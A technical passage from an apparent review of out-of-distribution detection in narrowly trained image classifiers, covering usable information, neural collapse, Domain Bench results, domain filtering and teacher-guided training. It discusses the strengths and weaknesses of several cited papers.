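The oracle can also overstate the loss. Its error is a lower bound only for linear detectors, though Li and colleagues treat it as one for every detector that reads the features. If the two tissue classes are centred at −3 and 3 and all out-of-scope images lie near 0, any linear score puts half the tissue images above the out-of-scope images and half below, so the oracle's AUROC is 0.5. The Mahalanobis score still catches nearly all the out-of-scope images, because they are six standard deviations from either class. A linear classifier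 is less likely to fail this way in hundreds of dimensions, but the oracle's error is still not a strict lower bound for the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores.

This qualifies the result for the largest model Li and colleagues tested, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which was trained by self-supervision on a vast collection of internet images. On ImageNet-OOD it still had more than 5% error from indistinguishable features, meaning that the oracle put more than one pair in twenty in the wrong order. Across the twelve models they compared, this error shrank only slowly with scale. The remaining error is good evidence that broad training does not make every new class linearly separable, but it does not show that the last layer, let alone the whole network, lacks the information needed to tell those classes apart.

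Earlier layers may hold more information about out-of-scope inputs than later ones. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) reports an experiment that trained linear probes at each layer of CIFAR-10 networks to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. The probes became less accurate in the later layers, where the representations also varied in fewer directions. When the original training covered more classes, the decline began later in the network.

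Earlier layers improve detection itself less reliably. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, compared seven families of pretrained vision models and found that a single intermediate layer rarely beat the last one. Averaging the scores of a few selected layers helped more. With CLIP, which learned to match images to captions, this reduced the average FPR@95 over four test sets from 42% to 31% for one model size. Supervised transformers hardly benefited. However, Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed each intermediate representation through the head or projection learned for the network's last layer, so a poor result for an early layer may mean that the head could not read the features there.

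### Usable information

Whether information counts as present depends on who is trying to read it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this into the definition. They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and find the one that best predicts a property $v$ from $z$:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(v \mid z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[z](v)\right]$$

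Usable information is the improvement over the best prediction the same family can make without seeing $z$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(z \to v) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(v) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(v \mid z)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does, but someone who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decryption makes that information usable, so processing can increase usable information, even though it can't increase mutual information (the data processing inequality).

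The definition lets us measure how much a feature has weakened. Suppose one coordinate of $z$ is 1 for cloth and −1 for tissue, with both equally common, and the allowed predictors are logistic classifiers whose weight is at most 1. The usable information is then 0.55 bits. If the coordinate shrinks to ±0.001, the usable information falls to 0.0007 bits, although the mutual information is still 1 bit.

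A feature can also be strong but hidden from linear predictors. One example is the toy encoder that outputs the class bit and whether it matches the domain bit. A linear classifier extracts zero bits about the domain from this pair, while a network with one small hidden layer extracts the full bit. If a feature has been erased, no family of predictors can extract any information about it. A probe's failure therefore rules out only information that its own family of predictors could extract. Xu and colleagues found the same in work on fairness, where representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one kind of neural network still revealed it to others.

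Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, used this kind of measure to track how a network discards information. They trained a ResNet-18 to report only whether an image's CIFAR-10 class had an even or odd number. At intervals during training, they trained a small nonlinear network to recover all ten classes from the ResNet's last layer. Usable information about the ten classes rose at first, then fell from around epoch 100 until almost nothing remained beyond the even-odd distinction.

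This is stronger evidence for erasure than a poor detection score, because the decoder learned from labelled examples and was not limited to linear functions. The decoder still gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, so a more powerful one might have found more. Kleinman and colleagues saw no such fall with batches larger than 128 images or with a low learning rate. A narrow task can therefore remove features that a network has already learned, but may leave them readable under other training settings.

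### Why injectivity does not make information readable

In one sense, a language model never erases anything about its prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that standard transformer language models that process text from left to right are, with probability one, *injective*, meaning that any two different prompts within the length limit lead to different representations at the last token.

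The proof starts with two fixed prompts and treats the squared distance between their representations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights that separates the prompts, which rules out the first case. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same representation. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, this extends to all pairs. Training preserves the result because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of weights with volume into a set with none.

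Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair that produced the same internal state. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the internal states of GPT-2 Small, although their algorithm needs the states at every position, not just the last. They conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason.

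That is correct if "information" means mutual information, but it offers little help to a detector. Injectivity guarantees that two representations differ, but it sets no minimum distance between them. The reconstruction algorithm tolerates noise only up to half the smallest distance between the candidates it must distinguish. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found that rounding a model's activations to 4 bits gave some different prompts the same representation, though rounding to 8 bits did not. The pairs that were hardest to tell apart also moved closer together as prompts grew longer.

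A larger problem is that distinct representations need not be organised in any useful way. A network that assigned each prompt a random serial number would be injective, but a probe trained on some prompts would learn nothing that applied to new ones. Judging whether a new prompt is out of scope would require a second model that could look up the prompt from its number and make the judgement itself, and the first model's representation would add nothing to the original text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to a model's output probabilities, so by the standard of injectivity even these contain the entire prompt.

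The theorem also doesn't settle the question for image classifiers. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem, and the proof requires activation functions smoother than the ReLU used in a standard ResNet.

### A procedure for telling the cases apart

Probes can separate the three cases in practice, but only with a baseline, since untrained networks already pass on much of their input. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), linear probes predicted a range of chemical properties from the representations of a network trained to generate molecules. Probes on an untrained copy did almost as well, with every score within 0.036 of the trained network's.

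Comparing a probe's accuracy with a baseline can also show that training weakened a feature, which the accuracy alone would not show. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks to classify images by shape, texture or colour, which varied independently. Linear probes recovered the two unused features better than chance but less well than from an untrained network, so training had weakened these features without erasing them.

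The procedure below requires known examples of out-of-scope inputs. Each should be compared with the in-scope class it most resembles, and the probes should be tested on inputs that were not used to train them.

1. Train a new linear probe on the last layer. If it separates inputs that the detector missed, the feature is present. Rescale the directions by their in-distribution variation and run the detector again. If detection recovers, the feature was weakened; if not, the detector is probably failing to read it for another reason, such as too many irrelevant directions.
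2. If the linear probe fails, try a small nonlinear one. Its size matters, because a sufficiently flexible map can find almost anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used unrestricted nonlinear maps to match a language model's internal states to the steps of an algorithm, and got a perfect match even when the model's weights were random.
3. If both probes fail, repeat them on earlier layers. Success there means that the later layers lost the feature or made it hard to read, and a detector may be able to use the earlier layer without any retraining.
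4. Run the same probes on an untrained network with the same architecture, and on a broadly trained one. If the untrained network does better than the narrow model, training has suppressed the feature. If only the broadly trained network succeeds, the narrow model may never have learned the feature in the first place, so there was nothing for its training to erase.

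## Loss of domain features when all training data come from one domain

The collapse theorem describes an ideal encoder, and a real one may keep more information than the theorem allows. Yang and colleagues studied real networks in two papers. The first measures how well standard detectors work on classifiers trained on data from a single domain. The second uses the shape of the representation to explain why detectors fail, starting from a pattern called neural collapse.

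### Neural collapse

A network often classifies all its training images correctly long before training ends. The loss keeps falling after that, because the network can still become more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late stage in three families of image network on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They found four changes in the last layer, which together they call *neural collapse*:

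1. The representations of each class shrink towards their class mean, so that images of the same class become almost indistinguishable.
2. The class means become equally long, measured from the overall mean, and equally far apart. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$, the widest even spread possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
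3. The head's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network comes to choose whichever class mean is nearest to the representation.

Neural collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its signs appear before the network reaches zero training error and grow stronger afterwards. Collapse also occurs mainly on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found it on training data but not on test data, for instance with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. None of the four properties of collapse concerns inputs from outside the training classes, so a network may collapse every tissue image onto one of six points and still place a handwritten digit somewhere else.

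### Measuring collapse

The covariance matrix of the representations splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}$$

The first part records how the class means scatter around the overall mean, and the second how individual images scatter around the mean of their own class. $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ has rank at most $C-1$, since three points lie in a plane and six points span at most five dimensions. Complete collapse means that $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is zero, so all the variance lies in those few class directions. A simple measure is the within-class share of the total variance,

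$$\rho_{\text{within}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{within}})}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the trace, tr, adds up the variances in all directions. In the earlier example of coarse and fine tissue, the class feature has a between-class variance of 9 and a within-class variance of 0.25, so the within-class share is 0.25/9.25, or 2.7%.

The other measure is the *effective rank*. Ordinary rank counts every direction with any variance at all, however small. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), replace the count with a quantity based on entropy. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction and $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is its share of the total, then

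$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

When $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective rank is $k$. Suppose a three-class network has variances of 9 and 9 along its two class directions, and 1 and 1 along two others. The shares are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp(0.719 + 0.300) \approx 2.77$$

If the two smaller variances shrink to 0.01, the effective rank falls to 2.02, but the ordinary rank is still 4. Some papers use the participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, for the same purpose. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank and describes a spectrum in much the same way.

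A low effective rank can mean that a feature was erased or only weakened. In the earlier example of a weakened domain feature, the effective rank is 1.0001 with the feature and 1 without it, yet the Mahalanobis distance could use that feature to detect cloth. Effective rank, like the mutual information in the collapse theorem, depends only on in-distribution inputs. A direction along which tissue inputs never vary therefore adds nothing to it, even if that direction could be used to detect every digit.

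### Domain-sensitivity collapse

In their 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues apply these ideas to narrow datasets. They split each representation into a part inside the main class directions and a part outside them, $z = z_\parallel + z_\perp$. Training on a single domain, they argue, concentrates the variance of $z$ in the class directions and suppresses the others, so that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z_\perp \rVert^2\big] \le \tau^2$$

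for some small $\tau$. They call the result *domain-sensitivity collapse* when the suppression affects out-of-scope inputs as well as in-distribution ones. It need not be complete, and neural collapse is its extreme form.

Suppose $z_\perp$ is small for both tissue and digits, and digits differ from tissue in the class directions only by a small discrepancy $\varepsilon$. The standard scores then lose their sensitivity to the difference between digits and tissue, for related reasons.

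The nearest-neighbour score measures ordinary distance. If every $z_\perp$ is close to zero, the distance between two representations is almost the distance between their $z_\parallel$ parts, and there digits resemble tissue. Yang and colleagues express this as a bound on the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, which is the average amount by which one would have to shift the scores of tissue to turn their distribution into that of digits:

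$$W_1 \le L_k\,\varepsilon + 4L_k\,\tau^2, \qquad L_k \le 1$$

The first step of their proof supports a term proportional to $\tau$ rather than $\tau^2$, which is a weaker bound when $\tau$ is small. The conclusion still holds because both terms vanish as $\tau$ goes to zero.

The softmax and energy scores depend on $z$ only through the head. Under neural collapse, the head's weights line up with the class means, so the head barely responds to $z_\perp$. The corresponding bound for the energy score is $\lVert W\rVert\varepsilon + \eta\tau$, where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the most the head can amplify any displacement and $\eta$ is the most it can amplify one outside the class directions. These scores can therefore fail even when $z_\perp$ is large, if $\eta$ is close enough to zero.

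The Mahalanobis distance is harder to defeat because it gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little. Yang and colleagues point out that practical versions add a constant $\lambda$ to every variance to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. This limits the contribution from outside the class directions to about $\tau^2/\lambda$. In the weakened example, the domain feature adds about 101 to the squared distance of an average cloth image when $\lambda = 0$, but only 1 when $\lambda = 0.01$. The argument therefore holds only if $\tau^2$ is small compared with $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is small enough, the argument doesn't apply to a feature that is small in absolute terms but large compared with its variation in the training data.

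The theory's weak point is its assumption that out-of-scope inputs such as digits have a small $z_\perp$ and an ordinary $z_\parallel$, because training on tissue directly controls only how tissue images scatter. Yang and colleagues use the weight-decay argument to support a small $z_\perp$, but it is exact only for a linear model. Collapse alone also cannot explain why detectors fail on narrow datasets in particular, because Papyan and colleagues also observed it on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that ImageNet's classes come from many visual domains, so its class directions themselves contain domain information.

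### Domain Bench

*Domain Bench*, from the first of the two papers by Yang and colleagues, tests detectors on 11 narrow datasets: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, waste, rocks, yoga poses, butterflies, playing cards and plant leaves. Yang and colleagues held out about a third of the classes in each dataset and repeated this with five random choices of held-out classes. The out-of-domain images came from eight other collections: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places, chest X-rays and three sets of everyday photographs.

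Yang and colleagues trained three models on each dataset. The first was a ResNet-50 initialized with ImageNet weights and trained with cross-entropy for 300 epochs. The second was a small DINOv2 vision transformer fine-tuned with cross-entropy for 75 epochs. The third was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of images with the same label and pushes apart those of images with different labels. They also ran the nearest-neighbour detector on DINOv2 without fine-tuning. The table gives the average FPR@95 over ten datasets, leaving out Rock, as they do in their own summary.

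| Model | Score | In-domain new classes | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy ResNet-50 | Maximum softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Cross-entropy ResNet-50 | Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| Cross-entropy ResNet-50 | k-nearest-neighbour distance | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Cross-entropy ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Maximum softmax probability | 65.4% | 43.0% |
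| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Mahalanobis distance | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| Contrastive ResNet-50 | k-nearest-neighbour distance | 61.5% | 32.9% |
| Untouched DINOv2 | k-nearest-neighbour distance | 79.7% | 0.9% |

The 2026 paper reverses the usual roles of the two kinds of input in FPR@95, defining it as the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the out-of-scope ones. Both papers use the same evaluation software, so the same definition probably applies to Domain Bench, including its results for colon tissue and digits. Random guessing still gives 95% under this definition, and the bounds from Fano's inequality do not change because they depend only on the average of the two error rates.

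Without fine-tuning, the DINOv2 encoder separates images from other domains from those in the training domain almost perfectly, so the images contain enough information to tell the domains apart. The trained classifiers are worse at this, but modestly better than DINOv2 at detecting new classes from the training domain.

The first paper's abstract mistakenly gives 53% as the FPR@95 for medical-image models on handwritten digits. That figure is the average over all eight foreign collections, for the softmax score on colon tissue. The figure for digits alone is the 38.2% given earlier.

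The individual results behind this average do not track how different the images look from the training images. The softmax score had an FPR@95 of 3.3% on chest X-rays, the only other medical images, and 96.1% on textures, slightly worse than guessing. Features that respond to texture are useful for classifying tissue, so the network probably kept them. Pictures of other textures may activate those features strongly and so produce confident predictions. If so, the score fails on textures because of features the network kept, whether or not it lost its domain features. The Mahalanobis distance, computed on the same representations, had an FPR@95 of 13.2% on textures.

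### Evidence that domain features survive

The gap between the scores is widest on the kidney-tissue dataset, Tissue. With the same ResNet-50, out-of-domain FPR@95 was 76.6% using the softmax score and 3.8% using the Mahalanobis distance. On an even mixture of tissue and foreign images, these correspond to error rates of 40.8% and 4.4%. By Fano's inequality, the softmax error rate implies that the representation contains at least 0.02 bits of information about whether an image is foreign, while the Mahalanobis error rate implies at least 0.74 bits, out of a possible 1. Most of the softmax score's errors on this dataset therefore come from failing to use information that the representation contains.

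The way a score is computed can also make this much difference. For the contrastive ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, the first paper reports an out-of-domain FPR@95 of 57.1% with the Mahalanobis distance, and the 2026 paper reports 4.1%. The nearest-neighbour results are almost identical, at 21.8% and 22.0%, so the networks are probably the same and the difference must come from how the Mahalanobis distance was computed. On Food, the 2026 figure is worse, at 89.9% compared with 49.6%.

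Yang and colleagues also measured the size of $z_\perp$ directly. On the six datasets that they class as severely collapsed, the average $z_\perp$ was larger for foreign images than for in-distribution images in 28 of 30 training runs. The same was true in all 10 runs on the other two datasets. They had predicted this result, but it fits poorly with their explanation of why detectors fail, because distance scores lose the signal only if $z_\perp$ is small for foreign images too. The run counts don't show how much larger $z_\perp$ was for foreign images, so the difference could still be too small for some detectors to use.

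*NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) provides similar evidence from broader data. As a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer were trained on CIFAR-10, the average representation of out-of-scope images became more nearly perpendicular to the class means. Whatever is perpendicular to the head's weights does not affect the head's output, but a detector can still use it. CIFAR-10 covers several visual domains, so this does not show that the same happens with colon tissue.

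### Does more collapse mean worse detection?

If collapse causes the failures, detectors should do worst on the most collapsed datasets. The 2026 paper reports the measurements needed to test this for eight datasets, all with the cross-entropy ResNet-50, whose representation has 2,048 dimensions. The two right-hand columns give out-of-domain FPR@95, rounded to whole numbers.

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Within-class share of variance | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
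|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 53% | 13% |
| Fashion | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 20% | 6% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 64% | 52% |
| Tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 77% | 4% |
| Yoga | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 35% | 30% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 50% | 14% |
| Garbage | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 35% | 14% |
| Rock | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 71% | 47% |

The first six datasets have an effective rank close to their number of classes, which Yang and colleagues treat as a sign of severe collapse. Five of the six also have very little within-class variance, so the network uses only about as many of its 2,048 dimensions as there are classes, which supports this part of the theory. The sixth, Yoga, has an effective rank of only 4.5, but 65% of its variance lies within classes, so a low effective rank does not always mean that the class means account for most of the variance.

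The link to detection is much weaker. Rock barely collapsed, yet its detection results are among the worst in the table with either score. Tissue collapsed severely and has the best Mahalanobis result. Across the datasets, the rank correlation between effective rank per class and Mahalanobis FPR@95 is 0.43, so the less collapsed models tended to do worse. With the softmax score it is 0.10. Eight datasets are far too few to establish a trend in either direction. Rock and Garbage, which Yang and colleagues treat as controls that support their theory, support only its prediction about which representations collapse.

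Rock may be hard to monitor for other reasons. Its training sets averaged only 1,245 images, too few to estimate variances in 2,048 directions, and its classifier was right only 67% of the time. Food, the other dataset with a very poor Mahalanobis result, had the least accurate classifier, at 53%. A network that has not learned its classes well may give in-scope and out-of-scope images similar features. Rock is also broader than its name suggests. According to Yang and colleagues, it contains close-ups of stone, landscapes with rock formations and a kitchen with a marble countertop, so out-of-scope pictures of places and textures may not look unusual beside its images.

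### Domain filtering

A more direct way to test the explanation is to supply the domain features that narrow training is supposed to remove, and see whether detection recovers. *Domain filtering*, from the first paper, supplies them through a second encoder and leaves the task model alone:

1. Run every training image through an untouched DINOv2 encoder, and record the distance from each representation to its 50th nearest neighbour.
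2. Set a threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
3. When a new image arrives, compute its distance in the same way. If it exceeds the threshold, reject the image as out-of-domain.
4. Otherwise, pass the image to a detector that reads the task model's own representation, which decides whether it belongs to a known class.

With the cross-entropy ResNet-50 and a nearest-neighbour detector in the last step, the filter reduced out-of-domain FPR@95 from 25.8% to 2.5%. FPR@95 for new in-domain classes barely changed, from 64.4% to 64.3%. For ReAct, a score that clips unusually large activations before computing the logits, the filter reduced out-of-domain FPR@95 on colon tissue from 61.2% to 0.7%.

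DINOv2's nearest-neighbour distance separated chest X-rays from colon pathology almost perfectly, with an FPR@95 of 0.1%. Yang and colleagues added the X-rays because DINOv2 learned from so many images that the other foreign test images may not have been new to it. They assume that it had seen neither X-rays nor colon pathology in training.

The filter depends on the training set having a clear boundary. On Rock, the unusual images raised the threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. Many out-of-domain images therefore passed the filter, and out-of-domain FPR@95 dropped only from 61.8% to 52.5%. Lowering the threshold to the 98th percentile reduced that rate to 27.9%, but the filter then rejects about 2% of ordinary images instead of 1%, and no later stage can recover them. Raising the threshold to the 99.9th percentile avoids rejecting those images, but it increased the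 average out-of-domain FPR@95 on the other ten datasets from 2.5% to 7.7%.

The result with the Mahalanobis distance as the second detector does not fit the procedure. Filtering reduced out-of-domain FPR@95 only from 16.2% to 11.8%, and on Food it remained at 39.1%, compared with 2.3% with the nearest-neighbour detector. If a filter rejects images outright and catches nearly all foreign ones, results should be similar with either detector. On Food, the DINOv2 distance alone had an FPR@95 of 0.6%. In the software, the filter apparently does not completely override the Mahalanobis score.

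Domain filtering works very well for handling images from outside the training domain. However, it is a weak test of whether narrow training erased the domain features, because it uses a second encoder instead of the task model's representation. The second encoder would help just as much if the task model had kept those features and the detector had failed to read them. A probe trained on the task model's representation would be a stronger test, but neither paper reports one.

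### Teacher-guided training

*Teacher-guided training*, from the 2026 paper, changes the narrow representation itself. A frozen DINOv2 encoder acts as a teacher, and the task model has to predict part of the teacher's representation while it learns the labels:

1. Compute the teacher's representation $u(x)$ of each training image, its mean for each class and its overall mean $\mu$.
2. Subtract $\mu$ from $u(x)$, then project out the directions that separate the class means. If $P_{\text{cls}}$ is the projection onto those directions, this leaves the residual

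$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})\,(u(x) - \mu)$$

3. Attach a small extra network $h$ to the task model and train it to predict the residual from $z$. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos(h(z),\, u_{\text{dom}}(x))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra task, normally 1.

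4. After training, discard the teacher and $h$. The task model then runs at its original cost, with any standard detector.

The extra term penalises the network for losing differences between images of the same class, which cross-entropy alone does not reward it for keeping. On the ResNet-50, the average out-of-domain FPR@95 over eight datasets fell from 25.6% to 13.9% with the Mahalanobis distance, and from 35.0% to 22.7% with the nearest-neighbour distance. With ViM, a score that combines the logits with the size of the component outside the main directions, it fell from 26.4% to 15.7%. However, the paper's separate results for each dataset average 22.5% before and 15.6% after with the Mahalanobis distance, a drop of about 7 points rather than 12.

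Classification accuracy rose on five datasets, including a gain of almost 8 points on Rock, and fell noticeably only on Yoga, by 4 points.

If low rank was the problem, detection should have improved most on the datasets whose effective rank rose most. Yang and colleagues write that the two grow in proportion and illustrate this with a chart of five datasets. The other three fit this claim less clearly. Yoga's effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47, the largest relative increase, but its Mahalanobis FPR@95 went from 30% to 32%. On Garbage, the average effective rank fell from 79 to 65 and the FPR@95 rose from 14% to 18%, which fits the theory. Results on both Yoga and Garbage varied widely between runs. Colon improved by 12 points with a rise of only 7 in effective rank, and Food improved by 17 points with a rise of 52.

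It is also unclear whether the method restores domain features in the strict sense. Subtracting $\mu$ removes everything that the training images have in common, including whatever marks them all as tissue. The task model therefore learns to predict how tissue images differ from one another, for example in stain or sharpness. Keeping more of these differences probably helps because a foreign image is likely to have unusual values for some of them. The improvement is good evidence that ordinary training leaves the representation less useful for detection than it could be, but it is not enough to determine whether the original network had erased the missing features, weakened them or never learned them.

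The benefits also depended on the task model, the score, and the weight $\lambda$. When the task model was itself a DINOv2, the Mahalanobis FPR@95 barely changed, from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a model has little to learn from a teacher with the same architecture and initial training. Scores based on logits sometimes became much worse. On Fashion, the energy score's FPR@95 rose from 16% to 54%. On EuroSAT, the energy score's FPR@95 was 10% at $\lambda = 1$ and 20% to 23% at the three other values tried. Choosing a good $\lambda$ requires examples of out-of-scope inputs, which a developer may not have.

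New classes from the same domain remain the hardest case, and the frozen teacher helps little by itself. The Mahalanobis distance on its features had an average in-domain FPR@95 of 81%, and 100% on colon tissue. The features do contain relevant information, although Yang and colleagues conclude that they contain none about tissue subtype. The AUROC on colon tissue was 0.29, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the distance usually ranked new classes as more familiar than known ones. Reversing the score would have given 0.71, which is better than guessing.

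For the ResNet-50, teacher-guided training lowered the average in-domain FPR@95 with the Mahalanobis distance from 70% to 59%, or from 68% to 63% according to the separate results. It did not help on Tissue or Rock. Yang and colleagues describe the detection of in-domain new classes as "largely unsolved" and attribute the difficulty to features that new and known classes actually share.

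## How collapsed features can still reveal new inputs

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that the more tightly a layer packed each training class together, the better it separated those classes from images of other things. The most tightly packed layers are the most collapsed, so detectors should do worst on them if collapse removed the evidence that an input is out of scope.

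### Collapse compared layer by layer

Harun and colleagues trained a VGG17, a convolutional image network, on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes and about 127,000 training images. They measured collapse at various layers as

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the class means do not differ. NC1 compares the scatter inside each class with the spread of the class means, so a lower value means stronger collapse.

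They then tested the layers on four sets of images from outside the training data. They measured detection error as the FPR@95 of the energy score. To measure transfer error, they trained a new classifier on a layer's representations of the new images and their labels, then counted its mistakes. Across layers, lower NC1 was associated with lower detection error (correlation 0.77) and higher transfer error (correlation −0.60).

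A layer can be useful for detecting new inputs but useless for distinguishing between them. If it maps all orchids and tulips to the same point, far from every training class, a detector using that layer catches them all, but no classifier using it can tell an orchid from a tulip.

Other work supports the finding on transfer. *The Tunnel Effect* divides a network into an "extractor", whose layers make the classes linearly separable, and a "tunnel", whose layers compress the result and make it less useful for new data. The split appears early in training and persists. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) names collapse in the intermediate layers as the likely cause. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, by Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, studied 20 published architectures, each with two sets of ImageNet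 weights. Measures of how far each set had compressed its classes predicted which one would transfer better in 73% of cases. The set with the higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better in only 37%.

The finding on detection is less secure. Besides being more collapsed, deeper layers usually support more accurate classification than earlier ones, and accuracy also affects an energy score computed from logits. Harun and colleagues also rescaled the errors on each image set to run from 0 to 1, so the correlation doesn't show whether any layer detected new images well.

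### Separate layers for detection and transfer

Because the two tasks seemed to need different representations, Harun and colleagues gave each its own layer. Their network begins with an encoder, which they train with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \min_{i\neq n}\lVert \bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert_2$$

Here $\bar z_n$ is the representation of the $n$-th image in a batch of $N$, scaled to length one. The penalty grows when neighbouring representations get too close, which discourages collapse. The encoder feeds into a two-layer projector, followed by the classification head. The projector's weights are frozen in the evenly spread arrangement that collapse produces. The method uses the encoder's output for transfer and the whole network's logits for detection.

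The table gives average errors over eight image sets, including flowers, birds, aircraft and pets.

| Network | Detection error, ordinary training | Detection error, encoder | Detection error, projector | Transfer error, encoder | Transfer error, projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 94.9% | 87.6% | 65.1% | 41.9% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18 | 97.4% | 86.2% | 69.7% | 47.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | 90.2% | 90.9% | 83.2% | 52.6% | 63.5% |

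The projector beats the encoder at detection in every row, but its error rates are still high. The ordinary networks did about as badly as random guessing, and ViT-Tiny's projector accepted 83% of the new images. VGG17's projector accepted 42% of the flowers and 99% of the aircraft. Some of the test images may not be out of scope, since one set consists of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

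Collapse is also less consistently related to detection across networks than across layers, so it does not explain the improvement alone. A trainable projector collapsed less than the frozen two-layer one (NC1 of 0.50 against 0.39) and had a higher detection error, 74.0% against 65.1%, as expected. But a frozen projector with only one layer collapsed slightly more than the two-layer one (0.38), and its detection error was 87.4%. Removing the encoder penalty made the projector collapse even more (0.26), but detection became slightly worse.

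### A three-class example

Suppose a network has learned to classify cats, trucks and airplanes, and its features have almost completely collapsed. Its class means form an equilateral triangle around the overall mean, with cats at $(4, 0)$, trucks at $(-2, 3.46)$ and airplanes at $(-2, -3.46)$. Each class has a standard deviation of 0.2 in both directions. The head's weight vectors point towards the class means and are half as long, so an average cat has logits of 8, −4 and −4.

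Most of the plane is now empty. A flower has no fur, wheels or wings, so it activates the learned features only weakly and lands near the centre. A dog lands among the cats because it has fur, ears and a muzzle.

| Input | Representation | Norm | Top softmax probability | Energy score | Distance to nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cat | (4, 0) | 4.0 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Flower | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
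| Dog | (3.8, 0.3) | 3.8 | 1.00 | 7.6 | 0.4 |

All the scores flag the flower, although the network has no feature for petals. Tighter classes make the flower stand out more, because 3.5 units is then a larger multiple of the ordinary scatter. None of the scores can reliably detect the dog, because about a fifth of real cats lie further from the cat mean than it does. This failure occurred in practice when Li and colleagues showed dogs to their three-class network.

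### Detectors built on collapse geometry

Several detectors use this arrangement. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) introduced NCI, which combines the angle between the representation, measured from the training mean, and the predicted class's weight vector with the representation's norm, or distance from the origin. In the example, the flower points only 22 degrees away from the cat direction, so a detector using only the angle might miss it, but its norm is about an eighth of a cat's. NCI does not need complete collapse to work. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts the angle measurement to language models, with the most likely next token in place of the predicted class.

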